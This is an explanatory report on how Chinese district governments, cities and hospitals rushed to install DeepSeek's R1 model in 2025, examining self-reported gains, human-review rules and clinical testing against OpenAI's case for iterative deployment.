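# The rush to install DeepSeek in Chinese government, hospitals and industry in 2025

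## What was released, and the assumption it tests

DeepSeek, an artificial-intelligence (AI) company based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it for free. R1 is a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to what users type. Within weeks, district governments, hospitals, state-owned firms and carmakers across China announced that they were using it. This rapid adoption bears on the argument by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, that releasing AI systems early lets people and institutions learn to live with the technology by using it while it is still fairly weak.

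R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In these steps it may try an approach, check the result and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model to do this. The company took its existing model, V3, set it problems in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could mark, and rewarded correct final answers without prescribing how to reach them. Further rounds of training made the output readable and rewarded helpful and harmless replies to ordinary requests.

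In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, then OpenAI's reasoning model. The scores on the model card, the fact sheet that accompanies the download, mostly support this, though DeepSeek measured them itself. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, R1 got 79.8% right and o1 79.2%. R1 did much worse at recalling facts, scoring 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 47.0% for o1. On a similar test in Chinese it scored 63.7%, below the 68.0% of V3, the model it was built from. An office that wants the right clause of a regulation should probably care more about the factual recall scores than the mathematics scores.

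DeepSeek calls R1 open-source, but "open-weight" is more exact because the company published the trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine what the model writes) but not the training data. Others can therefore run and alter the model without its developer. The MIT License, which covers the weights and the code, permits anyone to copy, change and sell them. The licence file in DeepSeek's folder on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, is dated 20 January. Some medical papers start their figures for the first weeks on 15 January, five days before the release note.

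The consultancy Trivium China (2025), in *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek*, says Chinese state bodies had held back from adopting language models because the best ones were either under foreign control or closed, which made them risky or expensive for these bodies to use. A foreign service would send a clerk's question, and any resident's file pasted into it, to a company outside China. A closed Chinese model such as Baidu's Ernie Bot avoided this, but the customer still depended on Baidu for access, on terms Baidu set.

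Downloadable Chinese models existed before R1, including V3, released in December 2024, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They were much weaker at the kind of problem R1 was trained on. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME and Alibaba's preview 44.0%, according to the model card. R1 was the first model to offer state bodies a Chinese developer, free weights and results near the American frontier. Chinese leaders also encouraged local governments to speed up deployment after R1, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, which says ChatGPT's appearance in November 2022 had shown them that their industry was behind.

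### Running a private copy

DeepSeek also sold access to R1 on its own servers, at $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many of the public bodies and hospitals in this story wanted a private deployment, which means running the model on an organisation's own servers or closed network. Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, write as neurosurgeons at a Beijing hospital that many hospitals regard an on-site model as the secure way to protect patients' data. A typical installation goes like this:

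1. A technician downloads the weights. For the complete R1 they fill several hundred gigabytes.
2. The technician loads them onto a server with graphics processors, the chips that do the arithmetic. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang then turn the files into a service that accepts questions and returns text.
3. The organisation connects the server to its internal network and blocks traffic to the outside. Questions and answers stay within the organisation.
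4. Staff load the organisation's own documents (regulations, manuals, past cases) into a searchable store. When someone asks a question, a search program finds the passages that match it best and places them in front of the model along with the question. The model composes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
5. A supplier builds the page or button through which staff reach the model: a chat window, a panel in the document system or, in a hospital, a link to the software that holds patient records.

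A buyer could skip the first two steps by ordering an all-in-one machine, a server sold with a model already installed.

Such a system relies heavily on its document store. R1 has no information about a district's internal rules, and Guo and colleagues concede that it cannot use tools such as search engines or calculators, so the surrounding software has to do the searching. Chang and colleagues recommend retrieval because it lets a doctor trace an answer to its source. They also say the main problem with DeepSeek is hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or invented. Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. The search program can still fetch an outdated rule, or the model can give a wrong answer even when it is supplied with the right one.

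A private copy also leaves its owner with duties the developer would otherwise have. DeepSeek receives no record of what people ask or where the answers fail, and it cannot repair a copy on somebody else's server. Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, roughly equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when the model is used with a separate "risk control system". The weights don't include such a system, so an office that downloads them has to build or buy one. Guo and colleagues add that further training of a public model can weaken its protections. A hospital that trains its copy on local cases could do this unintentionally, so it should check the protections afterwards.

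### Full-size and distilled versions

"We have installed DeepSeek" can refer to very different things. The full-size R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are used to produce each token. (Some catalogues list 685 billion because, according to SemiAnalysis, they include a 14-billion-parameter module that predicts several tokens at once.) Every parameter has to be held in memory, even when it is not in use, so the full-size model is expensive to host.

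Chang and colleagues write that eight A100 processors suffice. However, the largest A100 holds 80 gigabytes, so eight hold 640, while the published weights take up roughly one byte per parameter, or about 671 gigabytes before any working space. An organisation therefore has to compress the weights, which may reduce quality, or add processors. If it compresses them, it can truthfully report a "full-size" installation while running something a little different from the model that DeepSeek tested.

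On the same day, DeepSeek published six distilled versions of R1. It made them by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families to imitate about 800,000 samples selected from R1's answers. A Chinese office using a distilled "DeepSeek" may therefore be running an American model with additional training by DeepSeek, in which case Meta's licence terms still apply.

| Version | Model it started from | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
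|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size, 671 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 70 billion | Llama 3.3 | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9% | 33.8% |

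The model card's example command runs the 32-billion-parameter version on two graphics processors, and the smallest versions run on a good desktop computer. On these tests, the 32-billion model loses little of the full-size model's score, while the 1.5-billion model loses more than half. Neither test involves drafting a notice in Chinese or reading a patient's chart, so the table gives at best a rough idea of how the versions compare in an office.

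### From announcement to reliance

A press notice about DeepSeek could describe anything from a plan to a system that guided daily work, so it helps to separate adoption into four stages: announced, installed, used and relied on. Suppose a district government has a permit desk where twelve clerks process applications from new restaurants.

The desk has *announced* adoption when the district posts on its news account that the desk "has connected to DeepSeek". The post may refer to a working server, a trial account or an unsigned contract. The desk has *installed* the model when a clerk can log in, ask which papers a noodle shop must file, and get an answer, though perhaps only three of the twelve clerks have tried it. It has *used* the model when most clerks open it on most working days to draft letters or find a clause, and read the result before anything goes out. It has *relied on* the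 model when it turns down an application because the model's summary listed a fire certificate as missing, and no clerk checked the file.

If the model invented that missing certificate, the harm depends on the stage of adoption. Where the model is installed but unused, the error affects no one. Where a clerk uses the model and checks its work, the clerk loses a few minutes. Where the office relies on the model, the owner of the noodle shop loses weeks of trade.

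Each stage also requires different evidence. A news item proves only the first. A demonstration or an acceptance record can establish the second, and logs or a staff survey can establish the third. Reliance is hard to see from outside, but a breakdown would reveal it. If the server failed for a week, clerks who had only been using the model would carry on a little more slowly, but if they had been relying on it, applications would pile up or come out differently. Offices also do not always move through the stages in order. For example, a clerk who pastes a file into a chatbot on a personal phone is using AI that the employer never installed.

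### The case for early release

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive AI systems early and in steps, so that developers and society can learn from each. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives the classic statement of this policy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that "a gradual transition gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", as well as time to adapt the economy, put regulation in place and decide what they want while the stakes are still fairly low.

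About two years later, OpenAI explained why it had come to think so in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post that Fortune (2025) covered in March 2025. The post contrasts two views of progress. If AGI arrives in one jump, developers should treat today's systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld its model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

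The newer wording keeps the idea but puts more weight on time. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) writes that society has to contend with, understand and integrate each level of capability: "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time." He adds that this is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wanted an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, so that society's resilience could keep pace. They compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial once societies had introduced seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests. In this report, adaptation likewise means changes in rules, checks, skills and habits that reduce the harm a technology does once it is in use. By September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected and hoped for voluntary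 slowdowns until developers share safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

DeepSeek's release note contains no such argument, and OpenAI was writing mainly about its own products. R1 is still a reasonable test of the argument, because the 2023 essay lists open-sourcing models among the ways to spread the use of AI, and its claim about institutions does not depend on which company made the system. In a later, warier post, OpenAI asks anyone who shares weights widely to consider how a malicious user might modify them.

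OpenAI does not break the argument into parts, but it needs four conditions to hold.

New systems have to arrive in modest steps if what people learned from the last one is still to apply. How big a step R1 was depends on the measure. R1 came out weeks after V3 and doubled its score on the AIME mathematics exam, but the share of real software faults the model could repair on one standard test rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. The step was larger for a clerk who had never had a language model at work, because they had no workplace experience with an earlier one to draw on.

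Adoption has to be slow enough for people to learn from it. An office needs some weeks or months between installing a system and depending on it, so that staff can find out where it fails and managers can write rules about those failures. Adoption can also be too slow for learning, since people learn nothing from a system that nobody uses. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense".

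The lessons then have to reach people who can change the system or the rules. The argument in OpenAI's essay depends on a "tight feedback loop". A company that runs the model on its own servers can build one, because it sees failures and can change the model for everybody. Private deployment breaks that loop because the developer no longer sees failures directly. A clerk who notices an invented regulation can tell the supplier or a superior, but a city office, a national regulator or DeepSeek will learn of it only if somebody passes the report on.

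Finally, people have to be able to undo mistakes. OpenAI wanted public standards for when a developer should pull a model from use. No developer can pull an open-weight model, because the copies belong to whoever downloaded them. Each office can switch off its own server, which is easy at the installed stage but much harder once the old procedure and the staff who knew it are gone. Some decisions are also harder to reverse than others, since a patient may not recover from a wrong dose, while the owner of the noodle shop can apply again.

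## Local governments: Shenzhen and the cities that followed

The two best-documented cases of a local government adopting R1 are Longgang and Futian, districts of Shenzhen, a technology hub of some 18 million people next to Hong Kong. Shenzhen's districts have their own governments and data bureaus, and these two announced working systems within a month of the model's release.

### Longgang opens R1 to its officials

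Longgang district finished installing a private copy of the full-size R1 in the early hours of 8 February 2025, nineteen days after the model's release, and opened it on the government network the same day. The date comes from *几分钟取代几小时* ("Minutes replace hours"), a newspaper report by Xinhua and Red Star News (2025). Xi Wei, deputy director of the district's data bureau, told the reporters that the main purpose of a private copy was to keep government data in-house.

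Global Times reported in *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) that every department in Longgang could use the model. Shenzhen Daily reported in *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) that it supported over 20,000 civil servants. That is probably the number of people with access. It suggests that the model was installed, but doesn't show how many people used it more than once.

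Shenzhen's intermediate court has published better evidence, in the form of usage figures, for a different AI system, which it launched in June 2024. By March 2025 the system had carried out 4.74 million instructions and helped draft 160,000 judgments, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet for legislators about to visit Shenzhen.

Longgang had also used language models before R1. It had launched 34 AI applications since 2024, according to Global Times, while the Secretariat lists 40, including a writing assistant for official documents and a tool for forwarding complaints. R1 was a fairly small change for staff who had worked with these applications.

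### Futian's 70 accounts

Futian announced on its WeChat account on 15 February that it had deployed 70 "digital employees", according to *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees and first national AI goverance regulations* (Global Times, 2025). Shenzhen Daily dates the launch to 18 February. Officials use "digital employee" to mean a software assistant set up for an office task. Li Xiaoming, who heads the data section of Futian's data bureau, told Xinhua and Red Star News that each digital employee corresponds to one account. The accounts belonged to 35 government units, usually one or two each, and covered 240 kinds of task. An official who logs in sees a page of modules with labels such as "labour arbitration award" or "daily report on public opinion".

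All the accounts use the full-size R1 and a searchable store of 120 million government records from the past decade. Futian had released an earlier government model in July 2023, built on Pangu, a language model from the Shenzhen company Huawei. The Secretariat describes the connection to DeepSeek as an upgrade of that system to version 2.0.

The reporters followed one case in some detail. A man surnamed Hu had broken his leg at work and disputed his compensation, so he applied to the district's labour arbitration office. An official there prepared the award with the software:

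1. The official uploads the hearing record, the medical assessment of Hu's capacity to work, and the decision that recognises his injury as work-related.
2. The software looks up the rules that apply and extracts the key elements of the case, including the amount of compensation.
3. The official checks these elements and corrects them where necessary.
4. The official arranges the layout and clicks a button, and the software generates the award.

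This took no more than four minutes. Doing it by hand often takes over four hours, most of it spent copying, pasting and typing, according to Xinhua (2025). Li stressed that the software produces a first draft, which a person still has to review and revise.

Hu's protection depends mainly on the third step. If the software picks the wrong rule or misreads his wage, he gets the wrong amount unless the official notices. In four minutes, an official could check a few figures against the file but could hardly reread the hearing record. That check may be enough if the official knows the case from the hearing. But an official who knows it only from the software's extract has started to rely on the model, even though they still approve every award.

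The software does more by itself when it routes complaints. Residents complain about problems such as blocked drains or noisy building sites through 12345, China's non-emergency hotline, or the government's website. Futian's system gathers these complaints and assigns each to a department, in about a second according to Li. Staff at Futian's complaints and smart-city centre settle cases where responsibilities overlap or are unclear, chase slow departments and contact residents afterwards, according to the centre's 2024 budget. A misrouted complaint is easier to correct than a wrong award because the department that receives it can send it back, though the resident waits longer.

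### Gains the district reported about itself

Futian reported at the launch that the software corrected document formats with over 95% accuracy and cut checking time by 90%. It said the share of complaints sent to the right department rose from 70% to 95%, and that departments completed 25% more of their tasks on time, though the wording could also mean 25 percentage points more. It also said an assistant for safety work produced emergency drill scripts a hundred times faster.

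All of these figures come from the district. Global Times took them from the district's WeChat statement. Human Resources Online, in *Shenzhen Futian launches its first cohort of 70 DeepSeek-powered AI 'employees'*, took them from its website. Wang (2025), in *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*, got them from a district spokeswoman. The Secretariat relayed several of them to Hong Kong's legislators, qualified with "reportedly". None of these sources cites an outside audit or explains how the district took its measurements.

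Futian published these numbers 26 days after DeepSeek released R1, and the week-long Spring Festival holiday fell in between. That left very little time to install a model and find out whether departments met more of their deadlines, so some of the gains may come from a short trial or from the older Pangu system.

Some of the figures are also ambiguous. The district reported a reduction from five days to a few minutes, but accounts differ on which task this refers to. Global Times describes it as "personalized content generation", and Shenzhen Daily as customising administrative services. The spokeswoman told Wang that it was producing a government circular. The separate claim of an error rate below 5% may just restate the 95% format accuracy.

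Futian published another routing figure in June 2026, after introducing a second version of the software with AI agents (Wei, 2026, *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*). Liu (2026), in *民生类案调研一天办结 福田区43类AI数智员工赋能政务提质增效*, reports that four staff used to route more than 200 complaints a day by hand, on working days only. The software now works around the clock, with a routing rate of 89% and an accuracy of 82%.

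If the 82% applies to the complaints that the software routes, then out of 200 complaints it would send about 146 to the right department and 32 to the wrong one, and leave 22 for people to route. At the 95% claimed in 2025, it would have sent only about nine to the wrong department. The accuracy figure published after more than a year of use is 13 points lower than the one published at the launch, but the two may not measure the same thing. The earlier figure could come from a test on easy cases or include corrections by staff.

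Residents' views of the service are a better test than its speed. Song, Lin and Dang (2026) report in *43类数智员工上岗 深圳福田让AI走进政务一线* that satisfaction in follow-up contacts rose from 48% to about 70%. This figure again comes from the district itself. It covers the whole complaints service, so better routing, quicker repairs or more pressure on slow departments may all have contributed.

### A guardian for every account

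Futian issued its rules for this kind of software in September 2024, as the Secretariat notes, before R1 existed, although some news reports present them as part of the February launch. The interim measures cover "government-assistance intelligent robots", a term that also includes ordinary computer systems. They apply to a system if it uses AI to help with public duties, has some human-like traits, and can perceive, decide and interact at least partly by itself.

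The measures cover technical standards, ethics, security, permitted applications, and how such systems are bought and used. They set out duties for the department that uses the software, the supplier and a "guardian" (*jianhuren*, also the word for a child's legal guardian). Each department names an official as guardian of its digital employee. The guardian directs the software's work, must confirm anything it produces before it takes effect, and is responsible if something goes wrong. Li told Xinhua and Red Star News that the district wanted to prevent people from shifting responsibility.

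This is also why Gao Zeng, a deputy director of the data bureau, objected when parts of the press called the software "AI civil servants". He said the digital employees hold no official government post and only assist the staff. According to Human Resources Online, he also told reporters that they cannot make decisions independently. Only a human official can be disciplined for a bad decision, so calling the program a civil servant would blur who had made it. The name would also feed the fear that the program was taking somebody's job.

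Other governments did not share these reservations. Beijing called its business-registration assistant an "AI civil servant", and a development zone in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, announced that "digital civil servants" had started work there.

Futian adapted early, settling who was liable before it installed the model. The rule also gives one named person a strong reason to check, but checking takes time, and the software is meant to save time. A guardian who took one minute to check each of 200 complaints a day would need more than three hours. That would still be much less work than four people did before, but complaints would no longer be routed in one second. At night, unless a guardian is on duty, a complaint either waits until morning or goes out unconfirmed.

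The rule also does little to spread what guardians learn. In these reports, Li and Gao described no arrangement for telling the supplier or other districts about a correction, such as one to Hu's award.

Shenzhen's public chatbot has less protection of this kind. On 22 February, the city began a trial of "Shen Xiao i" on its services app to answer residents' questions about policies and services. Its answers were nearly 90% accurate in testing, according to the Secretariat. The city said human staff would remain available around the clock, but a resident who gets a confidently worded wrong answer about a benefit has no particular reason to contact them.

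### What the counts of cities include

Shenzhen offered R1 to all its districts and departments on 16 February (EyeShenzhen, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services*). *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025) reports that by the next day at least eight Chinese cities had announced that they were connecting DeepSeek to government services. The most often repeated count, by the Chinese technology think tank Zhiding, is 72 provincial and city governments by early March. Thome (2025) reported it in English in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*.

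Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and roughly 330 cities and other units at the level below. Seventy-two would be about a fifth of these, a large share to reach in seven weeks. The eight were a newspaper's minimum and the 72 came from a think tank's survey, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. In Thome's paraphrase, Zhiding described its 72 governments as having "fully deployed" DeepSeek, which could mean very different things. In Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia, it would mean a small application for chatting, filtering searches and correcting errors in documents, according to China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025).

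| Place | Reported in 2025 | What the government announced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzhou | 9 February | R1 and V3 on a city computing platform, where users can build their own document stores | Global Times |
| Guangzhou | 17 February | A model on the government network; a complaints hotline upgraded with DeepSeek "and other new technologies" | Jiang and colleagues |
| Hohhot | 17 February | R1 on the government network; use on the complaints hotline planned | Jiang and colleagues |
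| Ordos | 20 February | Chat, search filtering and error correction inside an existing application | China Daily |
| Beijing | 5 March | A 24-hour adviser for people who register companies and file forms | Thome |
| Guiyang | 10 March | A chatbot, a complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system | Thome |

All six places could truthfully claim to have deployed DeepSeek. Hohhot had a model on its network but was still planning its first uses. Suzhou provided computing that others could use, which is little evidence of how its own offices used DeepSeek. Guangzhou claimed that waiting times for callers fell 43% and that 97% of calls were sent to the right place, but it had changed several things at once, so DeepSeek's share of the improvement is unknown.

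A count of governments also gives every use equal weight, even though the risks differ. Ordos's error correction can do little harm, because the writer sees each change. Guiyang's dispatch system can recommend first aid before help arrives. A city official claimed that the system could help save lives, but a bad recommendation could also lead to a death.

The count of 72 may be too low in some respects. Longgang and Futian are districts, so a list of provinces and cities would probably include both under Shenzhen. Provincial services are also hard to count. *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (Global Times, 2025) reports that Liaoning province had connected its complaints hotline to DeepSeek by 19 February, but one such announcement may or may not represent all the cities in the province. The count is decent evidence that adoption spread quickly across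 the country, but it doesn't measure how many officials used the model or what they used it for.

Thome judged in late March that uses were still mostly limited to customer and business services. She saw no widespread reports of failures in government offices, though most systems had been running for only a few weeks. She also expected shortages of computing power and skilled staff to slow adoption.

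### Why officials hurried

In Zhengzhou, installations of DeepSeek followed within a week of an instruction from the city's most senior official. On Saturday 15 February, city officials attended a study session on DeepSeek with a professor from Tsinghua University. An Wei, the city's Communist Party secretary, told all of them to master such models and use them in decision-making. Zhengzhou Evening News (2025) reported that the city's university installed the full-size R1 on its supercomputer on 19 February, that staff at a service centre in the high-tech zone used DeepSeek to help someone register a company on 20 February, and that the zone completed its own installation on 21 February.

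Some of this work may have started before An's speech, so the speech may not explain all of it. But every department head learned from it what their superior wanted. Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so a department that did nothing would have been taking a risk. Other places held similar sessions. On 14 February, a development zone in Dalian, a port in the north-east, trained more than 1,300 people, including officials and representatives of over 500 companies.

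Rivalry between cities also encouraged adoption. *China embraces DeepSeek in public administration* (Torriti, 2025) reported that municipalities were competing to adopt the model, and their announcements often claimed a first. Longgang was the first government body in Shenzhen to install R1, and Zhengzhou's high-tech zone was the first in its city. Shenzhen was the first city in Guangdong province to offer the model to all its agencies, and Shenzhen Daily described it as the first in the country to announce a deployment in government. Because a government can claim a first as soon as it installs the model, whether or not anyone uses it afterwards, this competition rewards installation and announcement without encouraging careful use.

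Local governments also had an economic motive. In December 2024 Shenzhen promised up to 50 million yuan a year (about $7 million) to open up public services and other areas where companies could apply AI. Wang Yaowen, a deputy director of the city's data bureau, listed support for the AI industry among his three aims for using models like DeepSeek, along with better services and more efficient offices. In Futian, Gao Zeng, who explained the software's limits to the press, also headed the district's office for the AI industry and so was responsible for promoting the industry that makes the software. This needn't have distorted his judgement, but it is another reason for an outside audit of Futian's figures.

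The central government encouraged the rush more than directed it. By late March, it had not announced that it was using DeepSeek for its own work. The premier's annual report to the legislature that month called for the wide use of large models, but dozens of local governments had already installed one by then.

### Doubts among staff, residents and experts

Even the state press reported unease. An official who deals with the public told Xinhua that the software hallucinates, and asked whether it could understand what residents wanted and who would be liable when it failed. A man surnamed Lin, who had just passed the civil service examination, worried that AI might replace some posts before he had learned his job. Wang reported that one user on Weibo, a Chinese social network, praised Futian's efficiency but expected that officials would have to outperform their AI "colleagues".

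The guardian rule addresses the official's question about liability but not the one about understanding. Zhan Jianfeng, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Xinhua that AI handles repetitive tasks with clear rules well, but that it lacks human judgement when a policy is vague or a conversation is emotional, and can fall behind when policies change. Many complaints are vague or emotional, so the 82% routing accuracy in 2026 is roughly what one would expect if he is right.

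Experts disagreed about whether governments would rely on the software too much or too little. Wu Shenkuo, of the Internet Society of China's research centre, warned in Shenzhen Daily against over-reliance and the systemic risks it could create. Yuan Yue, who chairs the data company Dataway Horizon, worried that governments would install systems and then underuse them. In a 2025 Peking University bulletin, he wanted them to avoid being "heavy on systems, light on application" and to prove that a service works in real situations. By October national regulators had also warned agencies against indiscriminate adoption, in guidelines that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*.

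Yuan's worry seems more accurate for the first weeks. Li said the question he heard most often each day from Futian's staff was how to operate a digital employee. He took this as a good sign because it meant they were trying.

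## Hospitals: installed before they were tested

Hospitals adopted R1 as quickly as local governments did. Many wanted it to help doctors diagnose patients, and a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than a misrouted complaint. On 10 February 2025, three weeks after the model's release, the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou announced that it had installed R1. By early May more than 800 hospitals had done so, but researchers had published only a handful of studies of how well DeepSeek's models handled clinical cases.

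### Counting the hospitals

The published counts differ in what they include. Chen and Miao's letter *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) covers only tertiary hospitals, the top level of China's three-level ranking. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) dates that count to 25 February. Caixin Global (2025) counted top-tier public hospitals that had experimented with the model. *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted in The Star, gives a figure for hospitals of any level that used DeepSeek for diagnosis or decision support.

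For later totals, The Wire China cites a count of hospitals and clinics without naming its source. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a search from 3 May. In *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (2025), the legal scholars Wang and Zhou relied mainly on hospitals' official news, which they sorted by hand.

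| Date in 2025 | Number | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Nearly 90 | Tertiary hospitals | Chen and Miao |
| Early March | Over 100 | Top-tier public hospitals trying the model | Caixin Global |
| Early March | At least 300 | Hospitals of any level | The Star |
| May | More than 755 | Hospitals and clinics | The Wire China |
| 3 May | Over 820 | Hospitals of any level | Yang and colleagues |
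| June | Over 830 | Hospitals with a copy on their own premises | Wang and Zhou |

The two figures for early March probably differ so much because Caixin counted only top-tier hospitals. The June total may date from early May, since Wang and Zhou's map of the installations is dated 3 May. If so, most of the growth in these counts happened between February and early May, and the counts show little about the summer.

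Of the 830 hospitals, 445 were tertiary. China has about 4,000 tertiary hospitals and nearly 40,000 hospitals in all, so roughly one in nine tertiary hospitals had installed DeepSeek, compared with about one in fifty of all hospitals. Nearly half of the 100 highest-ranked hospitals had installed it. The gap is too wide to be explained entirely by small hospitals publishing less news about themselves, though that may account for some of it.

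Some entries in these lists are doubtful. *DeepSeek reshaping healthcare in China's tertiary hospitals* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), a preprint from February, includes Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, but the system it describes there is a model for reading tissue slides that Ruijin developed with Huawei. The preprint also credits DeepSeek with recognising blood cells at Liuzhou People's Hospital in southern China. R1 could not process images, so another program must have examined the cells, and R1 can at most have helped with the text.

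Other entries describe tasks that R1 can do. Shanghai Fourth People's Hospital connected a private copy to a store of more than 30,000 typical cases and the region's treatment guidelines. According to Chen and Zhang, doctors there enter the key facts about a patient and the system completes 80% of the record. A branch of Shanghai Sixth People's Hospital built DeepSeek into doctors' workstations, where it offers suggestions during diagnosis.

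No national order required hospitals to install DeepSeek. Chen and Zhang write that the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, had told all tertiary hospitals to integrate AI-assisted diagnosis by 2025. Others repeated this claim, but Wang and Zhou looked for a policy document to support it and found none. The notice that Chen and Zhang cite is a November 2024 reference guide that lists 84 possible uses of AI in health care. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals moved fast because the model was cheap and because publicity on social media made them afraid of looking backward. Cities competed in a similar way to claim they were first.

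Hospitals also installed different versions. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, read the WeChat accounts of China's 20 top-ranked hospitals up to 20 March 2025. Only six hospitals stated the size of their model. Five had the full-size R1, and one had the distilled version with 32 billion parameters. Eight of the ten early adopters that Lv and colleagues examined outside the top 20 ran only distilled versions. One of the paper's authors works for Digital Health China Technologies, which sells such systems to hospitals, so the paper's favourable account of the benefits deserves some caution. The list of versions is more useful, because it shows that a test of the full-size R1 is weak evidence of how well the models in many smaller hospitals worked.

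### What the leading hospitals disclosed

Jiang and colleagues, who work mostly in universities in Wuhan, carried out the most thorough review of these installations. They took the top 100 hospitals in Fudan University's 2023 ranking and searched each one's website and WeChat account in May 2025 and again in late June. They excluded articles that only described DeepSeek or announced a plan to use it, which left 58 installations in 48 hospitals. Thirty-three of these hospitals had announced 37 of the installations within a month of the first, on 10 February.

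The team also searched two databases of medical research and found 27 studies that had tested DeepSeek's models on clinical cases, not just examination questions. The table compares what the hospitals wanted the model to do with what researchers had tested, and shows how often each group named two of the risks.

| | Hospital installations (58) | Published studies (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with diagnosis | 35 (60%) | 8 (30%) |
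| Write clinical notes | 29 (50%) | 0 |
| Arrange appointments | 28 (48%) | 0 |
| Recommend treatment or medicines | 23 (40%) | 7 (26%) |
| Educate patients | 6 (10%) | 12 (44%) |
| Named unsuitable recommendations as a risk | 1 (2%) | 13 (48%) |
| Named hallucination as a risk | 5 (9%) | 2 (7%) |

In the 27 studies, researchers mostly tested how well the model explained illnesses to patients, which few hospitals planned to use it for. None tested it on clinical notes, hospitals' second most common purpose for it. None tested a hospital's own installation, with its particular version of the model and document store.

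Hospitals disclosed little about their own testing. They reported a test before launch for 21 of the 58 installations (36%), gave results for 13 (22%), and named risks and countermeasures for five (9%). No hospital described the cases it had used or how it had calculated its scores.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may test a system without publishing the details, but they still believe that most hospitals installed the model without a full assessment because there was so little time. A few doctors could learn something in an afternoon by running fifty old cases through the model, but finding out whether it changes patient outcomes would take months.

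Hospitals that published results claimed 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis and 85% to 95% in recommending treatment. In the independent studies, diagnostic accuracy ranged from 62.0% to 88.9% when researchers compared the answers with a known diagnosis, and from 75.5% to 92.5% when experts rated them. Accuracy in recommending treatment ranged from 63.9% to 87.0%.

These ranges come from different cases, so the gap does not prove that hospitals exaggerated. But some of the hospitals' figures are less impressive than they look. The claim of 100%, for example, concerned negative tissue slides (those without signs of the disease), and a program that called every slide negative would get the same score.

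The research was also limited. Twenty-two of the 27 studies used simulated cases, and half of the studies used 21 cases or fewer. With 21 cases, one more correct answer raises the score by almost five percentage points. The first study came out on 28 February and only one more appeared before April, so hospitals that installed R1 in early March had almost no evidence to consult.

Only five of the 48 hospitals reported any measures to control the risks after installing the model, such as choosing the training data carefully or tracing the model's citations. Fudan University Children's Hospital had a framework for monitoring the model's use in clinical decisions but gave no details. Only one hospital said that the physician remains ultimately accountable.

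### A test on real patient records

Yang and colleagues later tested R1 on real patients' records. Ten hospitals (nine of them tertiary) in seven provinces supplied 200 anonymised records from January 2025, and the team drew 50 at random across 14 specialties. They dropped three from the diagnosis test because the admission notes were too ambiguous. Each model received a patient's admission note with the diagnosis removed and had to propose one. Two specialists, who did not know which model had written each answer, then compared the answers with diagnoses that doctors had already checked.

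R1 got 30 of the 47 diagnoses fully right (64%). A reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team used through Microsoft's Copilot, did equally well. The weakest of the seven models got 21 right (45%), but with so few cases the differences between the models could be due to chance.

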